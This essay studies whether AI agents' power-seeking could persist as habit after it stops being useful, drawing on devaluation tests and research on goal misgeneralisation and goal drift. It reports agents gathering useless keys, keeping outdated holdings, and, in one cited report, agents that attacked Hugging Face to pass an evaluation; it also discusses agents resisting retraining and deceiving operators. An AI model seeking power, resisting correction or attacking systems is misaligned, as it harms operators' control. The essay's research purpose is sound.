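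By this reasoning, filling in a request form is unlikely to become an end in itself, because an agent can soon do it perfectly. Gathering resources is more likely to become one, since there are always more to gather. But Allport's theory was about human personality, and much of his evidence was everyday examples like the banker.

### Whether an agent without a plan has a goal

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an older OpenAI experiment in which agents playing hide-and-seek learned to build shelters from objects, although they earned rewards only for staying hidden. The shelters helped them hide, but this does not show whether the agents worked out that use each time or would have kept building after the seekers had gone.

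In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that an agent can have goals without planning, if it learned to act as it does because of what its actions lead to over a series of steps. For example, DQN learned to play Atari games by model-free learning. When a move earned no points but led to a position where points were available, DQN learned to value the move. AlexNet, a program that labels images, could not learn anything similar, because its answer to one image had no effect on which image came next. Butlin therefore counts DQN, but not AlexNet, as an agent with goals.

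On this view, DQN is still an agent after its engineers stop training it, because its past learning still explains its moves. An agent that kept making requests in both tests could have a goal in the same sense, since it learned to make them when they helped it finish jobs. Butlin says that this is not the psychologists' distinction between goal-directed action and habit.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, writes that agents that use a model to look ahead may be said to act for reasons. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even model-free agents can have intent, which matters because definitions of some harms, such as deception, depend on intent. Operators could accept these claims and still not know whether an agent would stop asking for computing time when they cancelled its job.

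Under a stricter standard, an agent has a goal only if knowing the goal helps us predict what it will do in new circumstances. Two programs might play noughts and crosses equally well, one by looking ahead and the other by looking up each position in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first can play to avoid it, while the second will keep making the old moves. By this standard, a devaluation test provides direct evidence about whether the agent has the goal.

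We can't predict the result just from knowing that the training was model-free. A language-model agent reads a description of each job before it acts. Model-free training could teach it to take the current instructions into account, and it might do so with a cancelled job even if it had never seen one.

### The many uses of power

A rat can do little with a food pellet except eat it, but an agent can use computing time and passwords for almost any task. An agent that requests computing time after the experimenter cancels its job may be expecting another job, planning to check its earlier work, or preparing in case the cancellation is a mistake. These are all sensible reasons, but in the table the request would look as if the agent wanted computing time for its own sake.

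The main difficulty in testing for power-seeking is that behaviour alone may not reveal which purpose an agent has. Hendrycks and colleagues note that control over one's surroundings is useful for good, bad and neutral purposes alike, so an agent may seek power without any desire for power itself. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives an example in which wandering at random becomes indistinguishable from looking for cheese.

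The experimenter therefore has to make the computing time useless for every purpose the agent could have. One way is to end the task completely. The experimenter notifies the agent that no more jobs will follow, that it should close the session in as few steps as possible, and that the system will then delete the agent's files and withdraw its access. The agent can still request computing time before it closes the session, but has nothing to use it for.

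The session should stay open for a while after the agent gets the computing time. If access ended as soon as the agent asked, even an agent that wanted computing time for itself would have little reason to ask. The instruction to finish quickly also gives the agent a small reason not to ask. Without it, an agent with no interest in computing time might still ask, since asking would do no harm.

The notice works only if the agent believes it. If cancelled jobs often resumed during training, a request after the notice would be a reasonable precaution. The experimenter can first show the agent several cancellations that turn out to be final. The request form is unavailable during this stage so that the agent does not learn to leave it alone.

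Another approach is to test the agent with a resource that has fewer uses, such as credits that only one program accepts. This makes it easier to be sure the credits are useless after the program shuts down. But a resource with only one use hardly counts as power, so an agent's treatment of these credits may be weak evidence of how it would treat administrator access.

### A published proposal for a machine experiment

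In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation experiment on an AI agent, but they want to use it to learn whether compulsive behaviour in people comes from excessive habit or from weak knowledge of what their actions achieve.

In one devaluation experiment, an agent earns rewards by responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The researchers then devalue the outcome. They can stop rewarding the outcome in a separate phase and let the agent discover this, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. They give no feedback during the test.

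If the agent relies too much on habit, it should ignore devaluation only after long training, and it should still know which response earns which outcome. If it doesn't know this well, it should ignore devaluation after both short and long training, and it should do poorly on questions about outcomes.

Schulz and Scheuber do not think these results would be enough, because an agent can solve a simple task in many ways. They also propose switching off the part of the agent's network that links cues directly to responses. If the agent's habits are excessive, this should make it sensitive to devaluation again, much as silencing part of the striatum did in Manusky and colleagues' mice. It should not restore sensitivity if the problem is weak knowledge. Researchers can try this only if they can distinguish the habitual and goal-directed parts of the network.

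Unlike a rat, a language model has read a great deal about habits, so it might keep responding after long training because people in its training text do. Schulz and Scheuber suggest testing for this with a *told copy*, an agent that reads a description of the training without going through it. If the told copy also ignores devaluation, the researchers cannot conclude that training did more than a description would. Before making this comparison, they must check on a separate task that the told copy can use such a description, because a small model might ignore it.

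Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 published studies that used psychiatric terms for machines or produced similar states in them. None of the studies of machines trained on text had used a test to rule out this explanation.

The researchers' experiment could distinguish habit from weak knowledge, but it was not designed to detect an agent that wants power for its own sake. To detect such an agent, they would also need to stop the action from yielding power.

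### Fixed weights and learning from context

An agent's tendency to request computing time can be in its *weights*, the numbers that training sets, or in its *context*, the text it is currently reading. The context may include a record of the agent's earlier requests, which could prompt it to make more. Schulz and Scheuber recommend starting a new conversation with nothing carried over. The tendency will disappear if it was in the context and remain if it is in the weights. The experimenter must also remove any memory file the agent wrote for itself, because the file would bring back part of the old context.

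Testing an agent with fixed weights resembles an extinction test, because the results of the agent's requests cannot change its trained tendencies. A rat's lever pressing fades during the test, but the agent starts every new conversation with the same weights, so the experimenter can repeat the test hundreds of times without retraining it.

A language model can learn from its context while its weights stay the same. If the agent sees three of its requests fail, it may stop making them for the rest of the conversation, then start again in the next one. A count of requests over a long conversation would therefore reflect both its trained tendency and what it had just learned.

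The context can also make an agent seem more persistent. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) counted how many times models measured a block before estimating its height. They warn that a model can get stuck repeating the same output, so the count does not distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour.

Both problems are smaller if the experimenter records only whether the agent makes a request before it has seen the result of any action. This gives only one yes-or-no answer per conversation, but the experimenter can easily run more conversations.

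### Choosing copies and checking what they know

The simplest control is an identical copy of the agent that did not go through the training. If the trained and untrained copies behave differently over many runs, the training must be the cause. Researchers cannot copy a rat, so they have to compare it with similar animals or with its own earlier behaviour.

This doesn't show which part of the training mattered, so Schulz and Scheuber recommend a further control with the same history except for the feature under study. If the experimenter suspects that the agent learned to make requests because they brought computing time, another copy could make the same requests and finish the same jobs but receive the time on a fixed schedule. Copies with different amounts of training are also useful, because a habit that comes from practice should be stronger after more practice.

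Telling an agent that computing time is useless is quick and leaves little room for confusion. But people sometimes respond differently to being told something than to experiencing it. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which people learned to fear a face by receiving a shock after it, by watching someone else receive one, or by being told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly to see consciously, only those who had received or watched a shock reacted.

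The experimenter can devalue computing time through experience by removing the request form and supplying the time on jobs where it makes no difference. If the weights are fixed, this experience has to stay in the agent's context during the test. If the experimenter updates the weights instead, the devaluation is further training and could change other behaviour, so a control copy should get the same amount of extra training on jobs where computing time still helps.

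The experimenter must also check that the agent registered the change. An early consumption test can alter a rat's later behaviour, but with an AI agent the experimenter can avoid this by copying the conversation just before the agent acts. The experimenter then asks one copy whether computing time still has any use and lets the other continue without seeing the questions.

A correct answer is not conclusive. Garrett et al. (2023) discuss another reason people may keep working for a devalued reward, even when they plan. They may infer that the devaluation applied to a different situation. An agent might similarly know that a cancellation notice arrived but assume it referred to another job. Experimenters should therefore ask the agent about the request it is about to make.

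Some agents may be unable to tell when computing time is useless. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that repeated failure can reflect limited ability instead of a lack of goal-directed behaviour. Everitt and colleagues deal with this by measuring a model's abilities separately and comparing its performance with what those abilities would allow:

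goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (possible − random)

Suppose an agent can identify useless computing time in 95% of written examples, and would avoid useless requests in 50% of jobs if it acted at random. If it actually avoids them in 59% of jobs, its score is:

(59 − 50) / (95 − 50) = 0.2

The agent is making little use of what it knows. The score does not show whether it does so out of habit or because it has another use for the computing time.

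### A worked example

Suppose researchers start with a language-model agent and keep one copy untrained. They train five copies on 200 data-processing jobs each and five more on 5,000 jobs each, with the jobs in a different order for every copy. They need several copies because the training of any one copy might have an unusual result, and running that copy many times would be like testing one rat many times.

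After training, the researchers freeze the weights and give every copy 200 new conversations in each of three conditions. In the ordinary condition, the job needs extra computing time and the old form works. In the cancelled condition, the agent sees the notice ending the task, but the form still works. In the disconnected condition, the job needs computing time, but a notice says that a new form has replaced the old one.

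The invented results below show how often the agents used the old form before seeing the outcome of any action. The last two rows are alternative results for the copies with long training.

| Training | Ordinary | Cancelled | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 2% | 3% |
| 200 jobs | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| 5,000 jobs, result A | 98% | 70% | 6% |
| 5,000 jobs, result B | 98% | 70% | 65% |

After 200 jobs, the agents request computing time only when it helps, so they seem to seek it as a means. The ratio used with the head-fixed mice is 0.5 when devaluation makes no difference. Here it would be 5 / (5 + 90), or about 0.05, after 200 jobs, and 70 / (70 + 98), or about 0.42, in both results after 5,000 jobs.

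In result A, the agents give up the old form when it stops working and use the new one in, say, 92% of those conversations. They are then pursuing computing time through whichever form provides it, even when they have no job. In result B, they often keep using the old form even though it gets them nothing, which suggests a habit.

A version of the consumption test could support these interpretations. In the cancelled condition, the researchers offer some agents free computing time through an unfamiliar menu. If the agents in result A accept 75% of the time and those in result B accept 4%, the second group resembles a rat that keeps pressing for pellets it would refuse. For the first group, computing time still seems to have value.

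The researchers also need to check that the agents understood the notice. Suppose that in 96% of the cancelled conversations, a copy of the agent correctly answers that computing time has no remaining use. If the agents still make requests in 69% of the conversations with correct answers, misunderstanding can't explain most of those requests. If a told copy, which has read about the training, makes requests in only 9% of conversations, then reading about the training does not produce the same behaviour, provided the told copy can use such descriptions on another task.

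Another possible explanation for Result A is that training rewarded agents for having computing time at the end of a session, perhaps because of a scoring mistake. The agents would then want computing time as a means to a higher score, a purpose the researchers had not removed. Researchers could test this by checking the training scores for such a pattern and training new copies without it.

The average of 70% could also mask differences between the copies. It would be 70% if three of the five copies made requests in every cancelled conversation and the other two did so in a quarter of them. The researchers should report each copy's rate separately, then look for differences in training that might explain why two of them mostly stopped.

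## What artificial agents did when a means lost its use

In several experiments, something that an artificial agent had learned or been instructed to gather stopped being useful. The researchers were not looking for habits, so their results leave open some of the possibilities that cancelling the job and disconnecting the request form are meant to separate. How much each result shows depends on whether the means was useless for everything the agent might want, whether the agent knew this, and whether its behaviour came from its weights or its context.

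### Surplus keys

The earliest of these experiments used a maze game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to collect keys and open chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and the agent earned rewards only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. Training lasted 200 million time steps and covered 100,000 different mazes.

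The researchers then tested the agent, without further training, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Half the keys now had no use, but the agent routinely went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it left the remaining chests closed and tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend.

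The surplus keys were useless, and collecting them delayed the reward from the chests. The tendency to collect them must have been in the agent's weights, because its network had no memory of earlier screens.

It is less clear that the agent could tell which keys were surplus. It could see the keys and chests, but it had never been in a maze with spare keys, so it had no reason to learn to compare their numbers. A rat in a devaluation experiment has at least had the chance to learn that the pellets are now disgusting. The agent had no equivalent experience, and its behaviour may show only that it never learned in training when to stop.

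The agent found its way to keys in mazes it had not seen before, so it was not repeating a fixed series of movements. Getting keys may have become a goal in itself, or the agent may have learned to respond to any key in sight by moving towards it. To tell which, the researchers would also have had to test the agent when its usual way of getting keys no longer worked. They report that the agent earned much less in the mazes with many keys, but not how often it took surplus ones.

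Another of their experiments shows that an agent's actions can depart from its stored values. In the game CoinRun, the agent learned to run right towards a coin, which was always beside a wall at the end of the level. One part of its network, the critic, estimated the value of each situation, and another, the actor, chose the moves. In the test, the researchers made the wall passable. The critic gave the highest value to standing at the wall, but the actor moved the agent through it all 114 times the agent got there.

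An agent that chose its moves using the critic's stored values would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The critic helps train the actor but does not choose its moves, so the actor can keep repeating a move that the critic's values no longer favor. This is closer to a habit of repeating an action than to an outdated estimate of its value, although the actor might instead have learned to treat moving right as its goal.

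### How much experience prevents the mistake

In CoinRun, placing the coin in a random spot in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and others, similarly reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later went for coins anywhere in the level.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the keys-and-chests game with two kinds of maze. Ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the others had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, agents gave too much priority to keys in the mazes with more keys than chests until those mazes made up about 10% of their training mazes. In another game, in which a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies on a dish, it was enough for 1%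 of the training mazes to be of the unusual kind.

The researchers also prove that training can fail to correct a mistake that affects the score only in rare cases. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and 1% of mazes have surplus keys. An agent that always prioritizes keys, but otherwise plays perfectly, averages at most 0.01 below the best possible score. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of that score, it may never remove the mistake, just as a compressed policy can leave out information that rarely matters.

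One remedy is to train more often on the mazes where the agent does worst. The usual measure of how badly it does is its *regret*:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

If each chest is worth one point and the agent opens only one of three because it spends its time collecting keys, its regret is 2. A training program that selects mazes with high regret will therefore give the agent more practice at leaving surplus keys alone.

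In practice, the best possible score may be unknown, and the program then has to use the agent's best score so far. If the agent has never opened more than one chest in a maze, its estimated regret there is 0, so the maze gets no priority for selection. In the keys-and-chests game, one method that relied on such estimates did worse than standard training. When the researchers calculated the best scores exactly, the same method prevented the mistake whenever training included mazes with surplus keys, even at the lowest proportion they tried.

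Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training made agents slightly more likely to pursue the cheese in the game with the dish. If persistence came from repetition alone, longer training should have made them less likely to do so. The result does not rule out a habit that grows with practice, because longer training also exposes agents to more of the informative mazes. A test for such a habit would give agents more training in the ordinary mazes while keeping their experience of the informative ones the same.

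### A key without a door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Raghu Arghal and others, describes a similar test of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model OpenAI released in 2025. The model could see the whole of a grid drawn in text and moved through it one square at a time. The prompt explained the symbols for a key and a door. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run.

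The researchers then removed the door. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. Almost 99% of runs still ended at the goal.

These figures are weaker evidence than they may seem. On average, only about 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal, so the 75% describes a small part of its behaviour. In an open grid, about half of random moves would also bring the model closer to the key. The game picked up the key automatically when the model reached the key's square, so collecting a key on a shortest route would have taken no extra moves.

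In another grid, the model could choose between two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half if it had chosen between the routes at random. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in a matching grid without the key. Because the route with the key was no longer than the other, a cautious agent could reasonably have picked up the key in case it turned out to be useful.

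The model had enough information to determine that the key was useless, but it may not have used it well. Arghal and colleagues reconstructed the model's internal map of grids without keys from its network activity. The map was blurred, especially at walls, and on average about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map. A blurred map could explain why the model made mistakes near keys, but it less easily explains why those mistakes tended to take it towards the keys.

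The researchers suggest that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not always override this association. They did not vary the model's training, so this remains a conjecture. They could test it by comparing copies of the model trained for different amounts of time on opening doors with keys.

### Returning from a temporary goal

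In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a temporary goal and observed whether they dropped it at the right time. *Goal drift* is an agent's departure from its assigned goal over the course of a task. The researchers present the experiment as a way to look for early signs of intrinsification.

Each agent managed an imaginary investment fund. Its main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in which the fund held shares. As a step towards that goal, it was instructed to maximise profits first, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to check the size of the fund and switch goals without a reminder.

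The profit phase lasted up to 64 simulated quarters. The researchers made sure that it ended with more than 95% of the portfolio in shares chosen for profit, then observed the agent for ten more quarters. They compared its behaviour with that of an agent that had pursued low emissions from the start, using two scores:

drift through action = share of budget invested in low-emission stocks by the comparison agent − share invested by the tested agent

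drift through inaction = share of high-emission stocks in the tested agent's final portfolio − share in the comparison agent's

If the comparison agent puts 90% of its budget into low-emission stocks and the tested agent puts in 80%, the tested agent's drift through action is 0.1. If high-emission stocks make up 5% of the comparison agent's final portfolio and 40% of the tested agent's, the tested agent's drift through inaction is 0.35. Negative results count as 0.

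The four models in the study, all released in 2024, differed greatly in how much they drifted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in any of 240 runs. It failed to sell some old stocks only in the hardest conditions, after a profit phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters.

The agents consistently drifted more through inaction than through action. For example, almost all the stocks Claude 3.5 Haiku bought were the right ones. But the longer the profit phase had lasted, the more of its old high-emission stocks it kept, even though its instructions told it to sell them.

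Failing to sell is different from the behaviour that a devaluation test measures, because a rat with a habit keeps pressing the lever, while an agent can keep its old stocks by doing nothing. Similarly, an AI agent might keep passwords it no longer needs without asking for more. This would not be a habit of acquiring access, though its operators would still want to know about it.

Arike and colleagues also asked the agents at the end which goal they were following. They report the answers from runs in which emails and news stories had also encouraged the agents to pursue profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in most of its runs. GPT-4o mini therefore seems to have lost track of its goal rather than knowingly acting against it from habit. But it was asked afterwards, so it could have inferred the goal from what it had just done.

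### Copying the record

A long profit phase puts more text between an agent's instructions and its later decisions, which might make the instructions easier to ignore. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Most drift scores were much lower, so length alone does not explain the drift.

They then tested whether agents copy patterns in the conversation. They kept the incoming messages from the profit phase but replaced all the agent's replies with random strings. The more of these replies the conversation contained, the more the agents drifted. The models that drifted most here also tended to drift most in the main experiment, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

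An agent that copies random strings cannot use its trading tools and receives the maximum drift score, even though it is not pursuing profit. The test therefore shows that agents may copy the form of their earlier replies, but it is weaker evidence that copying makes them keep pursuing an old goal.

The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini continue each other's conversations. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted more when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Most of the individual differences were not significant, and a large gap between the models remained.

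The drift resembles the repetition model of habit, but the repetitions were in the agent's context, and its weights did not change. Arike and colleagues accept that their results apply only to goals agents receive in a prompt, not those they acquire in training.

### Newer models and old holdings

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the stock-trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They reversed the two goals, so the agents first minimised emissions and then returned to maximising profits.

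The newer models consistently identified when to return to pursuing profit. Most drifted little in the ten quarters after a 32-quarter temporary phase. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, which seemed to identify the right goal but did not fully act on it.

In a harder version of the test, GPT-4o mini completed the temporary phase and ten further quarters, and each newer model then continued from its record. When the temporary phase lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently stopped drifting within ten quarters. Most of the others correctly identified the goal and invested new money for profit, but did not sell the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought.

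The measure of drift here combined purchases and holdings:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

Suppose a model invests every new dollar correctly but leaves 30% of the fund in old low-emission stocks, with the rest in profitable ones. Its drift score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.3. A model can therefore have a high drift score without buying any more low-emission stocks.

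These models knew the goal better than GPT-4o mini did in the earlier study. But the old stocks were less clearly useless, because they were still worth money, and keeping them cost only the extra profit that other stocks might have earned.

Unclear instructions may account for some of the failures to sell. In a related experiment, Menon and colleagues tested prompts with and without a statement that the budget included stocks the fund already held. GPT-5-mini drifted from its goal when the prompt omitted this statement but followed the goal consistently when the prompt included it. The effect on most other models was small. The goal-switching experiments already used the explicit wording, so ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole explanation there.

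Another experiment tested whether models would follow a complete change of instructions. Each model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then changed the goal in its original instructions to low emissions, without announcing the change, and observed ten more quarters. The GPT and Gemini models reliably adopted the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently did not, while the Sonnet version that reasons before answering usually did.

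The models may have failed because they did not notice that their instructions had changed, rather than because they had strong habits. Everything else in the conversation suggested that profit was still the goal. The researchers suggest that a model might also have noticed the change but chosen to follow the earlier record. Asking the model about the current goal in a copy of the conversation, just before the next trade, would help to separate these explanations.

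The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency department, agents sorted patients by whether they had insurance, while other information in the simulation pushed them to put the sickest first. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after a change of goal, only Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues think the results differed mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, though the models may also have had their own preferences about which patients to treat first.

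### Repeating an action that has just failed

An agent may also repeat an action immediately after its context shows that the action failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines this in small language models that use software tools. The paper measures how likely a model is to repeat a failed call, compared with making the correct call or one of two other wrong calls:

repeat probability = P(failed call) / [P(failed call) + P(correct call) + P(wrong call 1) + P(wrong call 2)]

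If a model gives these calls probabilities of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, its repeat probability is 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4. The paper also records whether the model's most likely response at every step would reproduce the failed call word for word.

Researchers could use the same measure after disconnecting a request form. It would detect a tendency to repeat the old request even in a model that usually made a different one. To check that the model was not just copying the failed request from its context, they could compare how likely it was to make that request when the context included it and when the context only described the failure.

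### When the reward moves during training

An agent that is still learning can eventually discover that an old action no longer leads to a reward. In 2022, Sargent, Barry and colleagues studied how long this takes in *Temporally Extended Successor Representations*. Their agents learned to cross a grid to a reward over 10,000 attempts, then had another 10,000 after the researchers moved the reward.

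The model-free agents kept heading for the reward's old location for a long time, so they were less likely to find the new one. Agents that used the successor representation, which stores where actions lead separately from the rewards there, changed their behaviour much sooner. The fastest of these could also learn to repeat a move several times before choosing again. In the hardest grid, it adapted about 3.5 times as fast as its nearest competitor.

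The model-free agents were slow to adjust even though the researchers had set the learning rate to 1, so each new result replaced the old estimate. They were slow because an agent reaches the old location through a chain of moves. If it walks straight there and finds nothing, only the last move loses its value. The move before it can lose value on the next trip, and so on back through the chain. With ten moves in the chain, the first move could keep its old value for at least nine trips.

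This experiment measures how quickly agents relearn, whereas a devaluation test is designed to exclude relearning. The agents had no information about the change until they reached the old location, and at first they had no better place to go. We would therefore expect even a sensible agent to persist early on, before it had found the new reward.

How an agent stores its experience also affects how long old behaviour lasts. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) examines learners that first acquired a rule of conduct from humans and then trained in an environment that rewarded only task completion. One network kept training on its full record of past experience. After about 21 encounters with each situation under the new rewards, its average probability of breaking the rule in one group of situations was 0.123, close to the 0.134 that its originally learned policy would have given.

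A learner that trained only on its newest observation began to abandon the rule within 50 rounds of training, when it had met each situation only about 0.35 times on average. The network with the full record kept the rule because it was still training on the old rewards in that record, not simply because it had practised the rule. By contrast, a rat can keep pressing a lever after it stops receiving the old, good pellets.

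The effect was the same when the learners started in an environment that rewarded only task completion. After 20,000 later rounds with humans, the network with the full record still broke the rule about 10% of the time. Old experience can therefore preserve bad conduct as well as good. Neither case involved gathering resources.

A designer can make such a learner give more weight to recent experience by gradually increasing the size of every reward, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did in *Reward Inflation*. If rewards grow by 2% every 100,000 steps, a reward is about 1.22 times (1.02¹⁰) as large as the same reward a million steps earlier. The method improved agents' average performance in video games and simulated movement tasks. The researchers did not test whether it helps agents abandon a means that has become useless, but their analysis suggests that the training method could affect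 how long an outdated behaviour lasts.

### Rewards can also make a model more flexible

Training on rewards does not necessarily make a language model keep relying on what it has learned. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes small language models that learned from 9 million puzzle games, where they might learn that a key opens a chest. The rule could then change, and a model had to decide whether a failure was a fluke or a sign of the new rule. The player in the training games used probability theory for this decision, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly.

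Before reinforcement learning, the models hedged between the old rule and a new one, as they had learned to do in their training games. After reinforcement learning, they switched more often when switching helped and less often when it did not, and the paper describes them as decisive rather than stubborn.

This tests whether a model learns that an action has stopped working. A model that passes might still keep using a key that works but opens chests with nothing useful inside. The title also points to a limit, since a model must sometimes try switching, and succeed, before reinforcement learning can strengthen its tendency to switch.

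### What is missing for a test of learned power-seeking

None of these studies tests whether power-seeking that an agent learned in training continues after it becomes useless. The main stock-trading and maze studies each lack a different part of such a test.

| Study | What the agent gathered or kept | Where the tendency came from | What a test of learned power-seeking would add |
|---|---|---|---|
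| Langosco and colleagues | Keys with only one use | Weights, after training with scarce keys | A resource with many uses, and evidence that the agent knew when it was surplus |
| Arghal and colleagues | A key with no use | Possibly weights, but the researchers did not vary training | Copies with different training |
| Arike and colleagues | Shares chosen for profit | Instructions and the record of earlier trades | Training that made the agent seek money without an instruction to do so |
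| Menon and colleagues | Old shares | Instructions and the record of earlier trades | The same training, and a new conversation for the test |

The keys are the closest example of a means that an agent learned to gather during training. But they could only open chests, so they hardly count as power. Money is more like power, but the trading agents pursued profit because they were instructed to, and the money they managed had few uses within the simulation.

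In another 2026 study, *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, researchers trained two identical copies of a language model on a game in which only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. They then kept only the weights and taught both copies a new task. The copy that had controlled its rewards learned the task faster, and the result held with other starting models and with a larger one.

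This tested new learning rather than persistence. Researchers could make the same comparison with copies of an agent by giving some copies computing time on request and others on a fixed schedule, then making the time useless and counting each copy's requests.

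## Judging whether rigidity makes power-seeking more or less dangerous

If an AI agent requests computing time out of habit, its operators can't stop the requests by cancelling the job the time was for, but they can probably stop them by closing the request form. A flexible agent that wants the time only for the job would stop if the job were cancelled, but closing the form probably wouldn't stop it. Whether rigidity makes power-seeking more dangerous therefore depends on which of these corrections the operators can make, and on how much harm follows if the correction fails.

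### When the purpose goes but the routine remains

Suppose a company discovers that its agents collect far more passwords than their jobs require. The easiest remedy is to change their instructions. The company might tell the agents that the job is finished, that the project has been dropped, or that they should never have been rewarded for having wide access. If the agents collect passwords only as a means to an end, any of these messages could remove their reason for doing so. But an agent that collects passwords out of habit could understand the message and still begin its next session by collecting them.

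The company might also wrongly believe it had solved the problem. In the stock-trading experiments by Menon and colleagues, several models identified the right goal without fully acting on it. Similarly, an operator who only asked a habitual agent about its goal could get a correct answer while the agent kept acting out of habit.

But the company can also retrain its agents, and a habit gives them no reason to interfere. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that AI agents are likely to seize power but accepts that an agent with an undesirable goal may have an incentive to deceive people about it. An agent with only a habit has no such incentive, so it should show the habit in any test that includes the cue that triggers it. Retraining may still suppress the habit without erasing it, as extinction does in rats, so the company should repeat the test in the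 original environment.

Running many copies of an agent creates a further risk, because they may all act at once. Suppose 1,000 copies each make a needless request on 1% of days. If unrelated events prompt the requests, the company will receive about ten a day and almost never more than 25. If every copy reacts to the same rare error message, the company might receive 1,000 requests on one day in a hundred and none on the others. The average is the same, but a system that easily handles ten requests a day could fail when it receives 1,000.

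Copies of a flexible agent can also act together, since identical agents with the same information will often reach the same conclusion. Copies with a shared habit are easier to study, because researchers who find the cue in one copy have probably found it for all of them. The company may then be able to stop every copy by changing the error message.

### When the usual action no longer works

The main reason to think habits are less dangerous is that they offer no way around an obstacle. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who walks to the door he has used for years, although he knows it recently closed for renovation. If he could act only from habit, he would be stuck outside.

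In the example, however, the professor realises his mistake and heads for a door that is still open. He had always wanted to get into the building, and the closed door made him think about how. An AI agent might respond to a closed request form in the same way. It has a reason to look elsewhere for computing time if its job still matters and more time would help, but not if the company has already cancelled the job. The company would therefore do better to cancel the job before closing the form, even though cancelling it would not by itself stop the habit.

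Balleine and Dezfouli argue that habits and planning collaborate as well as compete for control of behaviour, though they note that most researchers think of the two as competing. An agent might plan how to gain administrator access, then carry out each step with a routine it has practised thousands of times. The routines would make the agent faster without making its plan less adaptable, because rigid habits limit what an agent can do only if nothing more flexible directs them.

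Habits should also be more predictable. If operators know that an agent asks for wider access whenever a job description mentions a database, they can limit those requests or reword the description. They can't list in advance everything a flexible agent might try.

This advantage disappears if nobody knows the cue. A rat's habit may weaken in a new box, but an artificial agent might react to a phrase or a file format wherever it appears. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests with keys pursued surplus keys in mazes it had never seen. Operators would need to vary many features of a job to be confident they knew what triggered a routine.

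*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes OpenAI agents that kept trying to pass an evaluation, changed their methods when they met obstacles, and eventually attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Their persistence was flexible, though they were pursuing a passing score and not necessarily power for its own sake.

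### A rigid end with flexible means

An agent can have a rigid goal and still be flexible about how to reach it. For example, a manager might try every year to enlarge her department, whether or not it has enough work. When the firm freezes hiring, she brings in contractors. When it cuts her budget, she takes over a smaller team.

The manager may want a large department for its own sake, or she may adopt the same target each January without thinking about it. In the second case, she would be choosing her goal by habit. *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015) examines this kind of habit. Because habits adapt more slowly than plans, someone who chooses a goal by habit but plans how to reach it could quickly get around obstacles to a goal she is slow to give up.

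If an AI agent came to want computing time for its own sake, through intrinsification, cancelling its job would not stop it from seeking more, and closing the request form might not either. It would also have a reason to resist retraining, unlike an agent that only had a habit of requesting computing time.

Menon and colleagues raise a related concern about agents that do not drift from their goals. They write that agents currently pose a limited risk of deception and manipulation because they cannot pursue a goal steadily over a long task. Agents that resist drift would not have this limitation, and might also lack *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction from their operators.

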